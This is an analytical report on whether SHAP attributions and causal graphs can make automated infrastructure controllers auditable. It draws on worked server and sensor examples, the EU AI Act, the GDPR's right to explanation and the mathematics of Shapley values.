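# Can SHAP values and causal graphs make automated infrastructure decisions traceable?

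## Automated infrastructure decisions and the claim that they can be explained

Data centres, cloud platforms and telecommunications networks increasingly depend on software that adjusts them automatically. These controllers add and remove servers, move work between machines, change cooling temperatures and reroute traffic, and they must stay within limits set by law, contracts, physics or management. When an adjustment goes wrong, or a customer or regulator asks about it, someone has to find out how it came about. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how an adjustment was made from records.

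Suppliers and researchers often promise that SHAP values and causal graphs will make automated decisions traceable. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) assigns each input a numerical share of a model's output. A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. An engineer can add both to almost any controller, but it is harder to establish whether they let an outsider work out why the controller did what it did. That depends on how the controller works.

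### From telemetry to an executed action

A controller starts from telemetry, the stream of measurements that equipment and applications send out while they run. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey of how operators keep control of large AI facilities, lists power draw, coolant temperature, the signal quality of optical links and the carbon intensity of the electricity grid. Power readings might arrive every 30 seconds, carbon figures every five minutes and water use every hour, so software has to align them before the controller can use them. If it pairs a power spike at 14:03 with a carbon reading from 13:58, the controller acts on a combination of conditions that never existed. An auditor therefore needs the data the controller used, which may differ from the actual conditions in the building.

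The controller uses this picture to compute a proposed action. It can apply simple thresholds, such as adding a server when processor load passes 80 per cent. It can also use a solver, which searches for the best combination of settings under a list of equations and inequalities, or a neural network that has learned by trial and error. Some recent designs use a large language model. In *SAIR* (2026), an autoscaler for machine-learning pipelines, the language model receives the current state and returns target numbers, such as three replicas (running copies) of a service.

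Some systems check each proposed action against fixed rules before carrying it out. In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) built a controller for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across a cluster of machines. Their governing principle is that "reasoning is replaceable, but mutation authority is not". The planner can be a fixed procedure or a language model, but it can only pick from a short list of action types, and separate code checks its pick against quotas, limits on disruption, lists of forbidden targets and approval requirements. If the action passes, an executor saves the previous state where needed, changes only the named target, and undoes the change if a preset trigger fires. *SAIR* instead uses a validator that adjusts each requested change to the nearest permitted step, so the cluster always receives an allowed action whatever the model wrote. Cruzes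 adds a simulation of the facility that tests each proposal and issues a certificate, without which no action reaches the equipment.

The executed action can differ from the proposed action. Separate programs, sometimes from different suppliers, produce the two, so an explanation of the proposed action may leave out the step that determined the outcome.

Even when no rule applies, the choice of action can need explaining. Habibi and Leon-Garcia slowed down a test application by deploying a faulty version of one of its components. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which monitors processor load, either started more copies of the faulty version or never reacted. ARBITER restored the earlier version in all ten runs. An explanation that gives only high latency as the reason does not show why a system made the correct repair instead of starting useless extra copies.

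### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" causes trouble in this field because it has two meanings. Cloud administrators and lawyers use it for a rule, such as a limit on a cluster's power draw or a ban on moving data out of the country, while reinforcement learning researchers use it for the mapping from what the controller observes to the action it proposes. *BatchBench* (2026), a planned benchmark for autoscalers, lists both hand-written scaling rules and trained neural networks as policies to evaluate. Punniyamoorthy, Saksena and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Platform Engineering for Autonomous Cloud Operations*, count "policy violations", meaning broken rules, and later recommend reinforcement learning for "policy optimization", meaning improving the mapping.

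"Policy" can mean a limit that an action must respect or the controller's mapping from observation to proposal, and an auditor needs to know which is meant. "The decision complied with policy" is informative if it means that the action respected the power limit. If it means that the controller acted on its own mapping, it is true of every decision the controller makes. This report therefore calls the limit a rule and the mapping a control policy. The one exception is the term "policy-constrained optimisation", which keeps the older sense of policy as a rule and means choosing the best action by some objective among those the rules allow.

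Reinforcement learning produces a control policy without anyone writing it by hand. At each step the software observes a state (say, the number of running servers, the length of the queue and the current latency), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The designer chooses the reward, typically so that slow responses and wasted electricity both lower it. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The return is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that starting two servers gives a reward of −2 now and clears a queue one step later, for a reward of 3. With γ at 0.9 the return is −2 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7, so starting them is better than doing nothing, even though the immediate reward is negative. *Learning to Remember* (2026)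 trains an autoscaler for Kubernetes clusters in this way. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) does the same for data-centre cooling, where an action consists of two temperature settings and one training episode covers a simulated year. The trained policy is usually a neural network, which is a large table of numbers. Explanation methods are in demand here because nobody wrote down a reason for any particular action.

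### Why did it run twelve servers?

A small invented example can test most of the claims about these methods. A controller runs 10 servers on a quiet day, adds 4 when demand surges, and adds 2 when the queue backs up. A power rule caps the cluster at 12 servers. The proposed action is 10 + 4*s* + 2*b*, where *s* and *b* are 1 when there is a surge or a backlog, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The executed action is the smaller of that number and 12.

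| Demand surge | Queue backlog | Proposed action | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 10 |
| no | yes | 12 | 12 |
| yes | no | 14 | 12 |
| yes | yes | 16 | 12 |

Today both conditions hold. The controller proposes 16 servers, but the cluster runs 12. Customers notice slow responses, and someone asks why the cluster ran 12.

Several answers are true: demand surged, there was a backlog, and the power rule stopped the controller at 12. The rule was binding today, meaning that the cluster would have run 16 without it. On a day with a backlog but no surge, the rule is still in force and the cluster also runs 12, but the rule changes nothing. Either the surge or the backlog alone is enough to bring the cluster to 12, so removing only one of them does not change the executed action. The person asking may want to know why the cluster ran more than the usual 10, which the surge and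 the backlog explain, or why it did not run 16, which the rule explains.

Real controllers have many more inputs and far less tidy arithmetic. But in a case this small, the whole mechanism is visible, so readers can check any explanation of it line by line.

### The claim

Engineers have to repair controllers that misbehave, and managers have to answer for them, so it is sensible to want automated decisions explained. In the Cloud Security Alliance article *From Policy to Prediction*, Patel (2025) imagines a security system that blocks a login by the company's chief financial officer. If staff can't find out what the system reacted to, they must accept or override its decision blindly. Habibi and Leon-Garcia make auditability a design requirement, meaning that each action must be explainable by the evidence observed, the effect expected and the condition for undoing it. *Machine Learning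 Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) computes what slightly warmer supply temperatures would have saved under a hard temperature cap, and attaches safety and plausibility checks "in a form suitable for audit". The law also requires some automated decisions to be explained.

Proponents seldom make the whole claim in one breath. It has three parts, and different people hold different ones:

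1. SHAP values show what drove the decision.
2. A causal graph shows why the decision came about.
3. Together they give an audit trail.

Patel makes the strongest claim for SHAP. He writes that it "describes both what occurred and the underlying reasons" and lets staff see exactly which data led to a refusal. His evidence is a hypothetical login at three in the morning. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) makes a more modest claim. It applies SHAP to a learned controller for industrial compressed air, charts how much each input contributed to a single output, and recommends the charts for checking unusual decisions and for debugging.

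Punniyamoorthy and colleagues extend the claim to rule compliance. They recommend SHAP analysis, together with a visual display of the decision steps, to help engineers understand automated outcomes and "verify adherence to policy boundaries". In the example of the twelve servers, engineers would use SHAP values to check whether the controller respected the power cap. The paper's experiments don't support this use because none of them tested explanations. On a test cluster, the researchers measured repair times, which fell from 185.3 to 126.5 seconds, and rule violations, which fell from 4.2 to 0.3 an hour. They established that actions had complied with the rules by reading the logs of the rule-checking software.

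Tiwari (2026) interprets SHAP more carefully in *CredWise*, which presents a consumer credit system that estimates the risk of loan default and reports SHAP values beside each estimate. He treats these values as "model evidence, not as independent causal claims about borrower behaviour", and keeps them apart from the lending rules, which a separate component retrieves. The ranking of inputs by SHAP hardly changed between 2017 and 2018 (a rank correlation of 0.9959), but Tiwari explicitly declines to infer that the inputs cause defaults. In his view, SHAP values describe the model, and a reviewer who wants to know about the lending rules must consult them directly.

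The claim about causal graphs has a respectable argument behind it. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* reasons that explanations often require working out what would have happened had something been different, and that this requires knowing what causes what. Its graph represents the computation by which software arrives at its best course of action. Network engineers usually graph how a failure spread instead. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in network operations, describes causal diagnosis as a way to recover that spread, tracing a path from symptoms back to candidate causes. Such a graph might show why the queue grew in the twelve-server case, but it would not contain the power cap unless someone had added the controller and its rules. A graph may also be called causal without formal evidence of causation. Habibi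 and Leon-Garcia call the graph in ARBITER a causal resource graph, but explain that they mean "causal" in an operational sense. The graph records which request, machine and recent change belong together, and they make no claim to have formally established causes from observational data.

*From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a much simpler way to record why a decision was made. At each decision point, the software logs which signals fired, their scores, which thresholds they crossed and which branch it took. This requires neither SHAP nor a causal graph, but it doesn't show whether the signals were right.

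The boldest claim about the third part, the audit trail, comes from bank fraud detection. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) conclude that SHAP has the theoretical properties required for "defensible audit trails" under European data-protection law. They score explanation methods from 1 to 5, basing the scores on the literature rather than on measurements. SHAP gets 3 for auditability and 4 for traceability, for a weighted score of 3.40, which is "medium" on their scale. They then multiply this by 1.15 because the use is demanding, and the resulting 3.91 counts as "high". This adjustment is odd, because a stricter audit should not make a method more suitable for it. *Auditable Climate Risk Intelligence from Fragmented ESG Data* (2026) also presents SHAP as part of a workflow "supporting audit reconstruction", in this case for company climate reports.

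In Cruzes's design, a language model explains to the operator why a workload went to a given site, which limits were binding and which alternatives the controller rejected. He claims that this "makes automated decisions auditable". An explanation that correctly named the binding limits would answer the question about the twelve servers, but a fluent explanation can omit them. A sample in *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, explains an action by noting that one branch of the system is fairly cool, so the controller can send cooling to hotter ones. That may well be right, but it doesn't show whether any limit affected the action. Cruzes warns that language models can produce plausible errors, and he separately requires a signed record of every executed action and of the state in which the system validated it.

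*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) comes closest to the combined claim, but it is about credit and hiring. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that an institution publish its causal graph before it deploys a model, mark which paths of influence are allowed, and then sign a packet of evidence for each decision. The packet contains attributions, but not SHAP values. They reject SHAP because it doesn't commit the institution to any causal assumptions, which leaves the institution free to pick a flattering explanation afterwards. They tested the scheme on 10,000 invented loan applicants. In one version of the data, gender directly affected the outcome. With the correct graph, the measured share of applicants whose result changed through a forbidden path was 0.430. When they left out the arrow from gender to outcome, the measured share fell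 to 0.012, and the check missed the discrimination they had built in.

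## What an audit-grade explanation must do

Someone who asks why the cluster ran 12 servers may want any of four things. Traceability concerns what the records show happened. An explanation gives the reason the controller produced this output and not another. A justification gives grounds for accepting the action. Compliance means the action followed the rules. Evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of another. For example, Punniyamoorthy and colleagues recommended SHAP, an explanation tool, for checking compliance.

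A decision can have one of the four properties without the other three. Suppose that, in the example, a neural network has replaced the formula and a technician has switched off the code that enforces the power cap. The cluster runs 16 servers and trips the power supply. The logs hold every input, the software version, the proposed action and the executed action, so the decision is traceable. But nobody can tell why the network chose 16, the action broke the power rule, and nobody would defend the result.

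If we restore the formula, leave the cap off and delete the logs, an engineer who knows the formula can still explain the 16 servers, because the formula gives 16 only when there is both a surge and a backlog. But she has no record to show anyone, and the action was as unlawful and damaging as before.

A decision can also comply with a rule without being explainable or traceable. If a cluster runs 9 servers at the height of a surge, a power meter can prove that it stayed under the cap. But the formula never gives fewer than 10, so customers wait unnecessarily, and without logs nobody can explain the 9 or trace its source.

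Finally, suppose the cluster runs 13 servers, and again there are no logs. That number exceeds the cap, and the formula cannot produce it. The extra server kept an emergency telephone line working. The managers had set the cap only to save money, and they agree afterwards that running the server was right. They can justify the decision, but they cannot show how it was made or that it followed the rules.

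An auditor may have to establish all four, and each requires different evidence. Logs provide traceability and a meter can show whether the rules were met, but neither helps the auditor decide whether it was right to let customers wait.

### What the EU AI Act requires of infrastructure controllers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its technical duties to systems it classes as high-risk. It divides those duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

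Article 12 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically over their lifetime, to ensure "a level of traceability" that suits their purpose. The logs must record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for a power or cooling controller, so a provider could plausibly comply with a log that records executed actions and alarms but omits the proposed actions. Nobody could later tell from that log whether a rule had been binding.

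Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. These duties are to deployers, so an outside auditor benefits only if the deployer passes the information on.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as the security company FireTail notes in *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026). Unless another law requires longer storage, an auditor who visits once a year may find that the deployer has lawfully deleted half the year's logs.

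Article 12 applies only to high-risk uses, which Annex III of the Act lists exhaustively. Point 2 of the annex covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. FireTail also overstates the article's scope when it says that Article 12 applies to most enterprises that use AI in their operations and counts any use that affects "resource allocation" as high-risk. Under that reading, almost every controller that assigns servers or bandwidth would need the logs that Article 12 requires.

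The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret point 2 strictly. Cloud and data-centre services count as critical digital infrastructure only where a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive. The operator does not have to tell its software suppliers that it has this status, so a supplier may not know whether a customer needs a high-risk product. The system must also directly protect people or property from physical harm. The draft excludes systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost.

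On its web page *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission classes software that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not software that optimises a network or predicts its load. It also excludes software that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. The Commission accepts that this software's errors could affect the stability of the grid, but sees no direct link between the system and potential harm.

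In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) wrote the exclusion into the Act, so that systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation are not safety components. It added an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission published its draft guidelines two months before this amendment, and notes that they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

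A cooling controller is therefore hard to classify, because its purpose is usually to save energy but a failure might overheat equipment. Under the draft guidelines, assessors consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm, so separate hardware that shuts down hot machines would favour leaving the controller out. Without such hardware, the controller might be included if its failure could start a fire. The controller with the twelve servers is a simpler case, because if its cap exists to limit the electricity bill, it is an optimiser and the Act requires no Article 12 logs from it.

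Article 86 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, also gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the article expressly excludes systems under Annex III point 2. For the infrastructure systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires logging but not individual explanations.

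| System | Article 12 logs | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud centre run by a critical entity | yes | no |
| Server or network optimiser with no safety role | no | no |
| Credit scoring of individuals | yes | yes, unless other EU law already gives the right |

None of the logging duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then stay outside the Act until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator could run a control policy trained in 2026 for years without ever having to keep an Article 12 log.

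The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, and the *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

### The right to an explanation in data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, provides an older right to an explanation. According to a legal commentary from AlgoSoc, Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives a person no such right. The leading case on the GDPR right began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy.

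CK asked how the assessment worked. The company claimed its method was a trade secret and told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it provided, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but she had been refused the contract because the assessment had found the opposite.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not use them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data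 would have led to a different result. It reasoned that a person cannot contest a decision until she understands the grounds for it. In the terms used above, the law requires an explanation so that people can argue about the justification.

The ruling applies to few infrastructure decisions. The right to an explanation covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, use a person's data and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Ordinary adjustments of power, cooling and capacity don't use a profile of anyone. For example, a controller that decides to run 12 servers in a cluster uses total demand and queue length, and its decision is about the cluster, even if thousands of customers notice a delay. But a network operator that automatically disconnected a subscriber because of a profile of her past usage might well owe her an explanation.

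### Explanations for engineers and for auditors

Together, the articles of the AI Act discussed here and the Court's ruling require logs, output that deployers can interpret and explanations that people can understand. They leave the method to the company, and neither requires or endorses SHAP values or causal graphs. SHAP may help a company meet these requirements, but the company would have to show that it does so in the particular case. Mestre and colleagues say SHAP has the theoretical properties that data-protection law requires, but the Court set out no such properties. It asked whether the explanation was intelligible and described what the company had actually done.

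Technical standards could fill in the detail, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council gave this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal note in Legal 500, emphasises that they did not tie the new dates to the standards. The duties may therefore start before providers have an agreed account of what a log should contain.

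In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) proposes that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outcomes, and that these explanations should be understandable to users and correctly reflect the process that generated the output. It also proposes that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. These principles describe properties of a good explanation, whatever algorithm produces it.

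NIST's researchers also recognised that people need explanations for different purposes. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) wrote in the draft principles that no single explanation fits everyone. In a statement quoted in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), Phillips added that an explanation that satisfies an engineer may not work for someone with a different background.

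Engineers and auditors differ in more than background. Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, described an engineer's use of SHAP in a Help Net Security interview, *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* When a model is confidently wrong, his team first asks whether the fault lies in how the model was trained or in how it is used. The team then looks at similar inputs to see whether the failure is systematic, and checks whether the model's confidence is meaningful. It turns to tools such as SHAP only after these steps. Used this way, a SHAP value suggests where the fault may be, and if the suggestion is wrong, the repair fails and the engineers look elsewhere.

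An auditor rarely gets that correction, because the work ends in a written finding, and no failed repair will reveal that the explanation behind it was false. The explanation may also come from the operator under review. Debes calls explainability a "translation layer" between the people who build a system and the business that runs it. Auditors need that translation too, but they must also be able to check it against the system itself. Debes expects many companies to answer the AI Act with documents that look thorough but don't help anyone audit the system. This is one practitioner's forecast, unsupported by a survey, but nothing in Article 12 would prevent it.

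An auditor's needs also differ from those of someone like CK. A description of every step was useless to her, but an auditor would usually ask for one and can hire a specialist to read it. A short, clear statement that satisfies the Court may give an auditor far too little to check.

### Five audit tests

The following tests are this report's own synthesis of the law, NIST's principles and the way these controllers work. No regulator or standards body has adopted them.

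1. **Reconstruction:** from the records alone, an outsider can establish the inputs, the software version, the proposed action and the executed action.
2. **Faithfulness:** the explanation describes the process that actually produced the decision.
3. **Correct what-if answers:** where the explanation implies that a different input or rule would have changed the action, the controller really would have acted differently.
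4. **Coverage of the rules:** the explanation accounts for the rules that applied to the proposed action and identifies any that were binding.
5. **Independent checking:** someone who does not depend on the operator or the supplier can test the explanation without taking their word for it.

The list leaves out NIST's requirement that users understand the explanation, because what counts as understandable depends on the reader, and an auditor can bring in experts. It also leaves out the requirement that a system work only within its limits, because that concerns whether the controller should have acted at all, which is a matter of justification.

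The aim of the reconstruction test comes from Article 12. *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to applying the article, recommends logging each output with its inputs and circumstances. It also recommends giving every dataset a version number and every training run an identifier, so that engineers can trace a trained model back to the data and process that produced it. In the server example, a record passes if it shows a surge, a backlog, the version of the formula, a proposal of 16 and an execution of 12. A dashboard that shows only "12 servers" fails, because three of the four possible situations end with that number.

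An explanation can fit the records and still be false, so faithfulness needs its own test. NIST calls this property explanation accuracy, and the CJEU shares this concern when it insists on the procedure "actually applied". "The controller added four servers for the surge and two for the backlog, and the power cap then cut 16 to 12" passes this test. "The controller settled on 12 because demand was moderate" fails, although it is plausible and matches the number of servers. The information CK received appears to have failed in the same way. The Austrian court that referred her case saw clear indications that it contradicted the facts.

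The test of what-if answers comes from the Court's suggestion that CK might learn how different data would have changed her result. The Court had changes to personal data in mind, but for infrastructure the test must also include changes to the rules, since a rule may have decided the outcome. In the server case, a correct answer is that the cluster would have run 16 servers without the cap, and still 12 without the surge. The statement that the surge accounted for four servers is true of the proposed action, but a reader who subtracts four from the 12 that ran will conclude that the cluster would have run 8 without the surge, which the formula cannot produce. The statement fails the test if it leads readers to that conclusion without correcting it.

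The test that an explanation must cover the rules has the weakest legal basis. The AI Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates a high-risk system's compliance with the Act, and the GDPR lets people check that a company processes their data lawfully. Neither law requires an operator to report that a power cap altered a particular decision. The test is based on the difference between the proposed and executed actions. Its closest precedent is Cruzes's requirement that an explanation name the binding limits. An explanation passes if it reports that the cap was in force and removed four servers. Even a flawless account of why the controller proposed 16 servers fails, because it leaves out the cap. A statement that the action complied with all rules also fails, because it is true whether or not the cap was binding.

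CK's case also shows why the checker has to be independent. The Austrian court's expert wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores computed with the same rule over the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could verify the rest. The Austrian court feared that if people couldn't verify what they were told, any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be worthless. The CJEU did not grant her everything on the expert's list. It ruled that where a company claims trade secrecy, or where other people's data are involved, the company must give the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

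The same arrangement would suit infrastructure. An operator passes the test if it lets an auditor run the recorded software on the recorded inputs, under a duty of confidentiality, and the auditor also obtains 12. A written account alone, from the operator's own staff or language model, fails even if it is true. A digital signature does not remedy this, because it proves only that nobody has altered the account since the operator signed it, and it would not have made Kareem and Çeliktaş's incomplete graph any less false.

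## What a SHAP value computes

Whether SHAP values pass the five audit tests depends on choices that are not visible in the values themselves. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP applies this method to a model by treating its inputs as the participants.

### Dividing a result among players

Game theorists call the participants players, and any group of them a coalition. A function *v* gives the result *v*(S) that each coalition S would achieve on its own. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in the result when the player joins.

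That change can depend on who is already in the coalition. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. Let *v* be 1 for a coalition with a majority and 0 for any other. C contributes nothing if it joins an empty coalition or one that already contains both A and B, but it raises *v* from 0 to 1 if it joins either of them alone.

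A player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The three parties can join in six orders. The party that joins second always completes the majority, and each party joins second in two of the six orders. Each party therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

For *n* players, the Shapley value of player *i* is

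φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that excludes *i*, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of all *n*! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. For party C, only the coalitions {A} and {B} matter. Each has a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, which again makes 1/3.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

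- Efficiency: the shares add up to the result with all players minus the result with none.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of the player's shares in those two.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.
- Nullity: a player who never changes the result gets zero.

An equal split, for instance, satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it breaks nullity because it pays a player who never changed anything.

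### From players to inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a model's inputs as the players in a game and the model's output as the result. The output is the sum φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the output when no input is known and each other term is the SHAP value of one input.

In the server example without the power cap, the controller proposes 10 + 4*s* + 2*b* servers, which comes to 16 today. The reference is the quiet day, so an unknown surge or backlog counts as 0. The four coalitions give 10 servers with neither input known, 14 with only the surge known, 12 with only the backlog known, and 16 with both. The surge adds 4 whether it is added before the backlog (14 − 10) or after it (16 − 12), and the backlog adds 2 in either order. The SHAP values are therefore 4 for the surge and 2 for the backlog, and they sum to 6, the difference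 between today's 16 servers and the quiet day's 10.

For a formula like this one, which only multiplies inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut: the SHAP value is the weight times the difference between today's value and the average value in the reference. It shows how much the reference matters:

| Reference | Output at the reference | Surge | Backlog | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
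| Quiet day | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Day with a backlog only | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Day with a surge only | 14 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A past record with a surge on half the days and a backlog on a quarter | 12.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Every row is a correct set of SHAP values for the same decision. When the baseline is a day with a surge, today's surge has a SHAP value of zero because both days had one.

Being able to choose the reference can be useful. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests that a lender could choose a reference that matches a rejected applicant in everything she can't change, such as her age, so that the attributions cover only what she can change. But an operator who would rather not discuss the surge can choose a reference with the same surge, so that the surge gets no attribution. This is close to what Kareem and Çeliktaş feared.

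A reference of all zeros is not neutral either, because the attributions then depend on how the data are coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains one prediction about a man using two versions of the same model that differ only in how they code gender. With a reference of all zeros, his gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if men are coded as 1.

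Lundberg and Lee also claimed that their version of the axioms made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a method that always adds the inputs in one fixed order, which satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three conditions but not symmetry. For a product of three inputs that are normally 0 but are all 1 today, this method gives all the credit to whichever input is added last, so whoever chooses the order decides which input gets the credit. Shapley's formula gives each input a third.

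### What "unknown" means

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so to compute *v*(S), someone has to decide what replaces the inputs outside S. Shapley's axioms don't settle this choice, because they apply to *v* and not to the model. Different replacements give different methods, and Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this variety makes Shapley's uniqueness theorem meaningless as a justification for any one of them.

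Let *f* be the model, *x*ₛ today's values of the inputs in S, and *X*₋ₛ the values of all the others. There are three common choices:

- Single reference: *v*(S) = *f*(*x*ₛ, *r*₋ₛ), where *r* is one fixed input such as the quiet day.
- Marginal: *v*(S) = E[ *f*(*x*ₛ, *X*₋ₛ) ], the average output when the other inputs come from past data, whatever the values in S.
- Conditional: *v*(S) = E[ *f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ ], the average output over only those past cases that match today's values in S.

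Suppose backlogs happen mostly during surges. If the surge is known and the backlog is not, the marginal method fills in the backlog using all days, while the conditional method uses only days with a surge. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional formula, but it is hard to compute, so they assumed the inputs were independent and used the marginal formula as an approximation. Many authors call the marginal version "interventional", although it ignores how the inputs affect one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves "causal" for versions that account for these effects.

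### Two sensors that always agree

Redundant equipment, which is common in data centres, shows how much these methods can differ. Suppose a rack has two temperature sensors, A and B, that both read 1 when the rack is hot and 0 when it is not. The rack is hot half the time. Three control policies set the cooling on a scale from 0 to 1. One uses A's reading, one uses B's, and one uses their average. All three set the same cooling level in every state that occurs.

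The rack is now hot, so the state is (1,1) and every one of the control policies outputs 1. The table gives the SHAP values of A and B, in that order:

| Control policy | Single reference (0,0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Copies B | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Averages both | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

With the single reference, the software changes one input at a time, so it runs each control policy on (1,0) and (0,1). The outputs show which sensor the policy reads. The marginal values have the same pattern at half the size because they start from the average output of 0.5 instead of 0.

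The conditional method never uses (1,0) or (0,1), since neither appears in the data. Either sensor's reading is enough to show that the rack is hot, so adding the first sensor raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and adding the second doesn't change it. Each sensor gets half of the increase, or 0.25. The three control policies agree in every state the method uses, so it gives them the same SHAP values.

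The difference matters when a sensor fails. If A sticks at 0 on a hot rack, the control policy that copies A stops cooling, the one that copies B keeps cooling as before, and the one that averages the two cools at half strength.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal method using an abstract version of the control policy that copies one input. They distinguish a property of the world from the number that enters the program. Heat in the rack moves both sensors together, but an engineer can change the number the program receives for A without changing the number for B. To measure that number's effect on the output, she should set it and let the other inputs vary as they usually do, which is what the marginal formula describes. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg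 and Lee's approximation was right and their definition wrong, and they warn against trying to improve the software by making it more conditional.

Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to the conditional method. They trained a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and the method still gave those seven credit. An auditor checking whether a controller ignores a forbidden input could therefore wrongly conclude that the controller uses it. The method also fails when measurements rarely repeat. If no past case shares today's exact value for any input, the only match is today's case, so the first input added gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every input an equal share. Power and temperature readings with several decimal places would cause this problem. Counting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must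 be.

The case for the conditional method starts with an objection, reported in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), that the marginal method runs the model on impossible inputs. This is a serious problem with the sensors, because a neural network trained only on matching readings may output anything when they differ. Suppose it has learned to compute 11A − 10B. It still outputs 0 for a cold rack and 1 for a hot one, like the others, but the marginal method gives the hot rack SHAP values of 11 for A and −10 for B against (0,0). These values describe the formula correctly, but they don't resemble anything the controller has ever done.

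The conditional method can also reveal indirect influence. Chen, Janizek and colleagues built a mortality model that did not use body mass index, but the conditional method still gave the index credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use, such as waist circumference. A reviewer could use this result to notice that a model uses a sensitive characteristic through a substitute, though the researchers note that an ordinary check of correlations can find this too.

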